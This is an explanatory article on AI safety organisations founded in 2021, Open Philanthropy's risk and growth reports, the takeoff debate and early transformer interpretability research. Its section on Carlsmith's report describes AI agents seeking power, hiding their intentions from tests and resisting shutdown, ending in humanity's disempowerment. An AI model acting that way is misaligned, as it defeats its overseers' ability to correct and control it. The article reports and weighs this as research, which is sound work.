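# The AI alignment and safety field in 2021: Anthropic, Redwood Research and Eliciting Latent Knowledge

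## Which AI safety organisations were founded or became independent in 2021, and why?

Anthropic, a company, and two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), were founded in 2021. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), previously part of the University of Oxford, became independent the same year. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also covers misuse, accidents and the question of who controls the technology. Perhaps a few hundred people worked on these problems full time in 2021.

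Anthropic and ARC both grew out of the departure of most of OpenAI's safety team around December 2020. Redwood's founders wanted to turn alignment ideas into working techniques that the big laboratories could adopt. GovAI left Oxford because of a rule about who may hold two jobs.

### The field before 2021

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that began as a nonprofit, introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Given a few worked examples in its input, it could translate, answer trivia questions or write simple code, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. Earlier that year, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the prediction error of such models (their "loss", L) falls smoothly as the computing power used in training (C) rises,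 roughly as L ∝ C^−0.05. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11%, but this relationship held over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory with enough money could therefore expect to build a better model, even without new ideas, by training with more computing power.

GPT-3 also made the alignment problem easy to demonstrate. A model trained to continue text will repeat a popular myth as readily as a fact. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models generally did worse because they had learned to imitate human errors more closely.

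Little money went into solving this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, was the largest organisation working only on alignment. It spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and a similar sum in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's academic group at UC Berkeley, spent $1.25 million in 2021, and AI Impacts, which studies how soon advanced AI might arrive, spent $240,000.

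Yet the established groups were not short of funds. After large cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI ended 2021 with about $30 million in cash and pledges. CHAI had about $11 million. Each had enough for five or six years of planned spending. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the field's largest grantmaker, had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 alone.

Research plans that people still believed in were scarcer. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the unpublished project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Since 2017 his team had looked for a way to build advanced AI on new foundations that would avoid gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. The resulting network works, but its makers can't tell how just by inspecting it. Soares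 did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. But he thought the work was going too slowly for the time left, and he was no more hopeful about anyone else's approach. Most of MIRI's engineers left over the following year.

The founders of the technical organisations that started in 2021 assumed that dangerous AI systems would be developed from models like GPT-3, and that somebody had to learn to align those later systems.

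### The departures from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, along with "a handful" of colleagues. OpenAI supported the move and expected their new project to "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told his co-workers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. About a month later Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's alignment work on language models, announced that he had left too.

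Some outsiders were puzzled that Amodei's group left OpenAI, which was already paying them to do safety research. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said the group had shared two convictions: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers would have to add something beyond scale to give them good values. In an interview a year later, he denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it sold products as such. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

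Reporting in 2025 and 2026 complicated this story. For a 2026 Wall Street Journal account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies. They report real concern about safety, alongside years of fighting over power and credit. Amodei had kept Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the language-model project. In 2018 Amodei had agreed to stay only if Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He soon learned that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

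In his last weeks Amodei also wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. "Market" companies such as OpenAI hoped to do good by building and selling products. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Sutskever's evidence comes from sworn testimony he gave on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* covers a memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, which faulted Altman for taking no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. But he admitted he didn't know the exact conditions, and as chief scientist he was not neutral in a dispute over who ran research.

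The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest (Fortune, 2026), and the jury sided with him (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict does not establish why Amodei's group left, because Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

It seems to me impossible to separate the motives cleanly, 

since whoever runs research at a laboratory also decides how carefully it trains and releases its models. A fight over reporting lines was partly a fight over safety. Still, both accounts have Amodei demanding distance from Brockman or his removal, and a story of pure principle leaves that out.

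### Anthropic

Most of the group went to Anthropic, which Amodei founded with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), the company registered in California on 3 February 2021. Its staff included Tom Brown, the lead engineer of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director. All but one of its publicly listed employees had worked at OpenAI.

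On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a Series A, an early round of venture investment, of $124 million, more than sixteen years of MIRI's spending. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss foundation. Anthropic raised this much because the research it planned needed large models and therefore a great deal of computing power. Its staff would try to make such models more reliable, develop tools for seeing what goes on inside them, and build human feedback more tightly into their development and use. Anthropic published its first papers in December.

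Anthropic intended from the start to deploy AI systems as well as do research. Amodei said that he expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", but in the same statement he gave the company's goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. AI Business pointed out that this status requires only a report to stockholders every other year, with no audit or certification. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated purpose from its incorporation papers. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later versions "for the long term benefit of humanity".

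### ARC and Redwood Research

Christiano separately founded ARC in Berkeley in 2021. He had helped to invent the method of training models on human preferences, but he doubted that it would keep working, because people can only reward what they can judge and a sufficiently capable model will do things they can't judge. ARC set out to find a training strategy that companies could adopt immediately and that would still work as models grew stronger. Its work was theoretical and cheap compared with Anthropic's, and at the end of 2021 it was hiring but not looking for donations. It published its first report, on eliciting latent knowledge, that December.

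Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris started Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, on the simple model that a laboratory will align its AI if the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. Redwood would try to reduce the inconvenience by testing small-scale versions of alignment techniques on existing language models and solving the practical problems. A laboratory that later needed a technique could hire people who had already used it. The founders planned to leave most of the theory to others, especially Christiano, who joined Redwood's board and proposed one of its first projects.

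Shlegeris and his colleagues acknowledged that this might not be enough. They attributed perhaps 30% of the risk of an AI accident to cases where researchers more or less solve the problem in time but the laboratories don't use the solution.

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. This was one of two grants totalling about $20 million. Critics within the field later complained that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers. They also thought its main funder was too close to judge it, because one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board and many Open Philanthropy staff worked from an office that Redwood ran.

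The same few people appear across the field. Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, is also Open Philanthropy's main funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei. With so few funders, a new group could start within months, but researchers who disagreed with them had few other places to seek funding.

### GovAI leaves Oxford

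GovAI studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. Since 2018 it had been part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford one. Its leaders chose to make it an independent nonprofit. They had already been considering something similar, because a nonprofit would have far less administration and most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford.

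GovAI relaunched in October 2021 with Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role. It had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years. One reader of the announcement asked how a group with a DeepMind employee among its leaders could do honest research on regulating AI companies. GovAI's staff answered that people with a conflict of interest would not take part in the decisions it affected, and that no single sector would hold a majority on the board. GovAI took no money from private companies at the time.

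The move turned out to be well timed. Oxford had already barred the Future of Humanity Institute from raising funds in 2021, and it closed the institute in April 2024.

### The policy setting

Governments had only begun to take an interest. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a draft law that sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose requirements on others, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models like GPT-3 did not fit this scheme well because they have no single use, and legislators added rules for them before adopting the law in 2024. The British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was mostly about investment and skills, but it included a sentence stating that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. Many researchers thought this was the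 wrong thing to worry about. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave priority to the present harms of large language models: the energy they use, the prejudices they absorb from unchecked web text, and the fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru had lost her job at Google over the paper in December 2020.

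### The dispute over safety-minded companies

Anthropic's founders believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they set out to build it. The case against doing so is that a new frontier laboratory adds competition, which pushes its rivals to spend more and release models sooner. Its reputation for safety may make this worse by attracting researchers and investors who would otherwise have avoided building stronger models. And because computing power costs billions, the company has to sell products, which gives it much the same incentives as its rivals. Critics could point to OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit with a safety mission and which AI Business was calling "something of a Microsoft vassal" by June 2021.

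Anthropic replied at length in March 2023 in an essay called *Core Views on AI Safety*. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need large models to work on. It also argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have worried people among its leading developers, where they can influence industry norms and policy. The company accepted that it might speed up AI development. As evidence of good faith, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November set off a race between AI companies anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

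That episode partly supports the reply, since the race did start without Anthropic's product. But the restraint lasted about a year and ended once a competitor had moved, roughly as the critics had predicted. The argument depends on how fast the other laboratories would have gone if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration with the US securities regulator, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering to date, raising more than $81 billion, about 650 times its Series A, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

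The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers write that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds its own stronger successors, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety brand to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The organisers point in particular to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signers as a rare coalition, and their views do differ widely. They include Soares of MIRI, who thinks the race itself may kill everyone, and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'*, Guillaume Verdon, who promotes building AI as fast as possible under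 the name Beff Jezos. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

People whose views differ that much can't agree on whether Anthropic should slow down, but they all accuse it of not acting on its own warnings. A reader can accept that accusation and still think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it.

In 2023 Anthropic added one safeguard that it lacked in 2021, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has since joined it. The trustees now have to choose directors for a company with public shareholders.

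## What did Open Philanthropy's 2021 reports conclude about AI risk and economic growth?

Open Philanthropy funded work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI, so it had to decide how much of its money to spend on AI risk. Its staff tried to work this out in a series of long reports called the "worldview investigations". Joe Carlsmith, an analyst there, concluded in April 2021 that there was about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His colleague Tom Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century, meaning that world output would grow by at least 30% a year. Both figures were personal estimates, and in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) called his views rough and unstable and separated them from Open Philanthropy's own.

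Both men drew on a 2020 draft by another colleague, Ajeya Cotra. She had estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. She put the probability of "transformative" AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. If that was right, Open Philanthropy needed to know how likely such AI was to end in disaster. It also needed to know whether economics gave any reason to dismiss dates that early.

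### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined one route to an existential catastrophe, loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. In this scenario, people build capable AI agents whose objectives are wrong in some way, and the agents seek power because it helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasted such agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it.

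The argument concerns "APS" systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

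AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves, but it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system need not match humans at everything, but it could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also use the answers in its plans.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so the six numbers multiply.

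| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
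| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised tools might do most of the valuable work without any of them planning strategically. That now looks less likely, because AI companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

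Most of the argument about alignment concerns the third premise. Developers who use machine learning search for a system that scores well on some measurable test. They don't choose its objectives directly and can't easily inspect them, a difficulty that ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge was meant to reduce. Carlsmith therefore expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet. They can limit what it is able to do, monitor it, and train hard against any power-seeking they see. Tests should also catch many bad systems, unless the systems hide their intentions. Competition may still tempt some companies to deploy a system they have doubts about. Carlsmith put the probability of the premise at 40%.

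For the fourth premise, he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people time to react, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. He gave the fifth a low probability because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than everyone losing control. He offered little argument for the sixth.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain would have raised his original estimate to 9.9%, the product of his probabilities for the last four.

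### Does multiplying the premises bias the answer?

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the result as tentative. When he used low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He objected partly to the method. Most people are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the combined probability. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% from six premises, whatever the evidence. People also find it hard to judge a later premise as if the earlier ones had come true. Someone who has vividly imagined a world full of badly aligned, strategically aware AI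 systems might not give it a 60% chance of recovering.

Soares thought it more natural to see the risk instead as something that can happen in many ways. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith's framing treated safety as the normal state, disrupted only by a chain of bad events. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that framing, several things have to go right, and multiplying their probabilities would lower the chance of *safety*.

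Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. He also restated the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gives about 5%. To check whether gloomy wording had swayed him, he wrote versions that negate each premise, and these put the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe at about 95%. He admitted that these checks were weak because he was already used to his six numbers. He also conceded that his product was a lower bound, since AI could seize power without every premise holding, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

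The format matters less than Soares suggests. Someone who assigns 95% to each of the six premises gets an overall probability of 74%. Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and how well people will respond when it fails, and rearranging the premises won't settle either question.

Open Philanthropy also sought outside reviews, and its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked each reviewer for rough probabilities. One reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, doubted the step from intelligence to power-seeking. Several researchers had tried to prove this step mathematically, and Thorstad raised five challenges to their theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The argument must show that a system trained by a particular company, for particular purposes, will try to take enough power to disempower humanity. That doesn't follow just because nearly every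 agent would find a little more money or computing power useful.

Carlsmith's report doesn't depend on those theorems. He chose not to treat AI systems as maximisers of some mathematical quantity, and he limited his claim to agents that plan with an understanding of power. This makes his argument informal, and he has since accepted part of the criticism, writing that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own report, had paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face, such as what it could lose if it tried to gain power and failed.

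### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. The economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles output every 23 years. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years. No country has ever sustained even half that growth rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether this record made Cotra's forecast absurd.

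He found two conflicting trends. Income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for 150 years, at about 2% a year. Over the last 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. The annual rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

Davidson's preferred explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when people there began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore the loop, because a richer society could build more AI workers even if people didn't have more children.

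A simple growth model makes this more exact. Let output be Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is about one third. If people invest a share s of output in new capital and nothing wears out, capital grows each year at the rate

sY/K = sA·(L/K)^(1−α).

With a fixed number of workers, the ratio of labor to capital (L/K) falls as capital accumulates, and growth slows. In Davidson's example, extra laptops eventually add nothing because nobody is left to use them. Better technology can offset this, but it comes from human researchers, and their number has had to grow exponentially to keep technology improving at a steady rate.

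Now suppose AI can do any job that a worker can. Society can then buy labour just as it buys machines, so L rises in step with K. In suitable units the equation becomes Y = AK, and capital grows at the rate sA. If technology stands still, this rate is constant, though it may be high. If AI also does the research, growth accelerates, because more capital means more research, which raises A and so raises the growth rate.

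In this model, growth can accelerate even if good ideas are getting harder to find. Economists often write the yearly improvement in technology as A^φ·X, where X is research effort and φ measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. One estimate for the United States puts φ at −2.1, which means they make it much harder. If X grows in proportion to K, the two growth equations imply that K ends up roughly proportional to A^(2−φ), or A^4.1, so doubling the growth rate takes about 17 times as much capital. But each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before.

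Taken literally, this model implies infinite output at a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson answered that every model holds only within a limited range, and that growth could exceed 30% a year long before it reached physical limits.

Economists mostly disagreed with Davidson's conclusion. In the survey he relied on, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average under 5% a year to 2100. Davidson replied that the organisers had shown the experts only 20th-century growth figures and hadn't asked about advanced AI.

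In his conclusion, he put the probability of explosive growth at "more than 10%", multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then causes such growth. In an appendix he gave his actual estimate, about 30%. He based it on a 45% chance that by 2080 an AI can do any job a person can do remotely, an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that nothing unforeseen would prevent it. These multiply to 27%, and he added a little for other causes. He wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He thought growth was more likely to slow down, because population growth is slowing and there will be fewer new researchers.

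### The bottleneck objection

The objection Davidson took most seriously came from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If production needs many different tasks, the ones that nobody can speed up will hold back the whole economy. In Davidson's example, machines may make the bread and cheese for sandwiches a thousand times faster, but if a person still has to put the sandwiches together, they come out only as fast as that person works. This may be why a century of automation has not raised growth. Once farming became efficient, it shrank to a small part of the economy, and growth then depended on the slower sectors.

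Davidson agreed that this could prevent explosive growth, but he had three replies. Once AI has automated most thinking, an enormous amount of it can go into automating the remaining tasks or finding ways to do without them. It might be enough for explosive growth if one country removes its bottlenecks. And even a permanent bottleneck takes time to limit growth, so the economy could grow explosively for a while before it does.

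Software is the first industry where this is visible on a large scale, and so far it looks like the sandwich. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

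The evidence on AI research itself, where Davidson's feedback loop would probably start, is more mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

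None of this has yet shown up in world output, which grew by a little over 3% in 2025. That counts only slightly against Davidson, who already doubted that explosive growth would come before about 2040. The gap between code written and software released is better evidence, because it shows a bottleneck limiting output in an industry where AI is already strong. But it doesn't show how long the bottleneck will last once AI can also do the testing and planning.

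### A forecast from failure alone

The 45% in Davidson's calculation came mainly from Cotra's work, but he gave some weight to his own report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). In it, he imagined somebody who had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the conference that founded the field of AI. He asked what this person should expect, given that each year they learn how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

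Davidson treated each year as a trial that might produce AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional formula for such problems, gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. That would have made AGI 91% likely within ten years of 1956, which is implausible for an ambitious research project. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and chose a 1 in 300 chance for the first year.

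Every failure then lowers the chance a little. After n failed years it is 1/(300 + n), so after 64 failures it has dropped to 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Six decades of failure barely change the forecast, because somebody who began at 1 in 300 never expected quick success. The first guess does most of the work. Starting at 1 in 100 gives 9%, and at 1 in 1,000 only about 1%.

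Davidson's central estimate was higher, about 8%, because calendar time is a poor measure of effort. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, a fast-growing field completes many more trials in the same 16 years, and the estimate rises to 8%. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each of the three measures (calendar time, researcher work and computing power) and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is about 8%, close to the result of his fuller calculation.

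The method leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems are. Davidson meant it as a starting point that people would adjust using such evidence, and there is far more of it now than in 2021. The method still supports the modest conclusion that unfulfilled promises of AGI since 1956 are a weak argument against it arriving soon.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Neither Carlsmith nor Davidson settled how suddenly the change would come. In November 2021, MIRI published written discussions in which Paul Christiano of ARC and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this transition, known as "takeoff".

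Christiano expected AI takeoff to be gradual, which he had defined in 2018 as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would still be explosive, but there would be some warning. His main reason was that if a technology is going to be hugely valuable, many people will try to build it. Somebody will therefore make a mediocre version before anybody makes a great one, and the mediocre version will already be changing the economy.

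Yudkowsky thought AI might cross some threshold and become overwhelmingly capable while the economy still looked fairly normal. He argued that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also expected regulation and institutional inertia to keep early AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine, so economic output might hardly change before AI crossed that threshold. The speed of takeoff matters a great deal for safety because researchers can practise on weaker systems and learn from their failures if takeoff is gradual, but may be unable to recover from the first serious failure if it is sudden.

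Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because their predictions for the next few years were similar. They found one difference, which was how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school pupils. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%.

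Yudkowsky won, but he had given the outcome a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so he should gain only a factor of two in credibility, as Christiano had accepted in advance. In early 2022 Christiano had also written that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Progress in mathematics was faster than he expected, but less sudden than that suggests. Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold in 2024, though they took up to three days over some problems, so anyone watching the scores could see the gold medal coming a year ahead.

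## What did the first research at Anthropic and Redwood show?

Anthropic and Redwood both first practised on systems too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's researchers worked out how very small language models complete a repeated phrase, and soon found similar mechanisms in large ones. Redwood tried to build a filter that would never let a story-writing model describe an injury, and fell well short. Its method, adversarial training, only doubled the time people needed to fool the filter.

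Both projects are relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Anthropic's research might help developers see what a model has learned, and Redwood's might help them catch failures that happen only on rare inputs.

### Taking a transformer apart

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had earlier led a project at OpenAI to study InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. His team identified neurons that respond to curves, wheels or windows, and traced the connections through which later neurons combine these signals to detect, for example, cars. They called these groups of connected neurons "circuits". This work is an example of mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a network computes from its weights (its parameters) and its activations (the numbers it produces as it runs).

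Language models needed new tools because they have a different design, the transformer. On 22 December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which describes a method for analyzing transformers part by part. They started with models of two layers or fewer, whereas GPT-3 has 96.

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer does a calculation on these lists and adds the result to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the "residual stream" and treat it as a channel for passing information between layers. Because layers only add to it, whatever one layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it out.

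The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons, process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their small models.

An attention layer contains several "heads" that work side by side, and each head has two parts that researchers can study separately:

- **The QK (query-key) circuit** sets where the head looks, meaning which earlier tokens it takes information from.
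- **The OV (output-value) circuit** sets what the head copies from those tokens, and so how it changes the prediction.

For a model with one attention layer, this gives a formula for the scores of all possible next tokens after position i. Leaving out some rescaling steps, it is

scoresᵢ = U·E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U·OVₕ·E·tⱼ

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, E is the matrix that turns tokens into residual-stream numbers, and U is the matrix that turns those numbers back into scores. Aₕ(i, j) is the share of head h's attention that goes to token j, and it depends on the QK circuit. OVₕ is the matrix that determines what the head copies.

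The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. Each of the other terms is a path from some token through one attention head. The paths' contributions are added together, so a researcher can examine each path separately.

### What zero, one and two layers can do

With no attention layers, only the first term is left. The model can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

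With one layer, the model can also use an earlier token. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* gives the example "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A head has learned that "Doctor" often comes before common surnames, so it finds "Smith" earlier in the sentence and raises the score of "Smith" as the next word. Such heads mostly do this kind of copying. By one mathematical test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying.

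The formula also predicts a peculiar mistake. The QK circuit links the earlier word to the current one, and the OV circuit links the earlier word to the next one, but neither circuit links all three. So if a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. This was an early case of researchers using a model's internals to explain its failures.

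"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" qualified its claim to understand the one-layer model, comparing that understanding to knowing how to query a database too large for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table for one OV circuit has some 2.5 billion entries.

If "Smith" is replaced with an invented name, "Gigamuru", a one-layer model fails because it can't have learned anything about the word. A two-layer model can succeed, because heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have written. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used this ability mainly to form what they called "induction heads".

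Suppose "Mr Dursley" has appeared in a story and the text has now reached "Mr D". The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley".

1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The residual stream at the first "urs" therefore records that the token before it was "D".
2. At the second "D", an induction head in the second layer looks for a position whose preceding token was also "D". It finds the first "urs".
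3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "urs", which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.
4. Once "urs" is in place, the same two heads produce "ley".

Induction heads follow the rule that if B followed A before, B is likely to follow A again, whatever A and B are. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times. The model couldn't rely on learned word associations, but its induction heads still found the right positions. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood researchers later used the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" to identify two likely induction heads in a small model.

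A software bug in the original analysis had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that looks back several tokens. The explanation of the basic mechanism still held, but even this tiny model was more complicated than first thought.

### From small models to large ones

The paper's biggest limitation was that it studied models without MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a normal transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so the method could explain less than a third of a real model. The team had tried to interpret MLP neurons and mostly failed.

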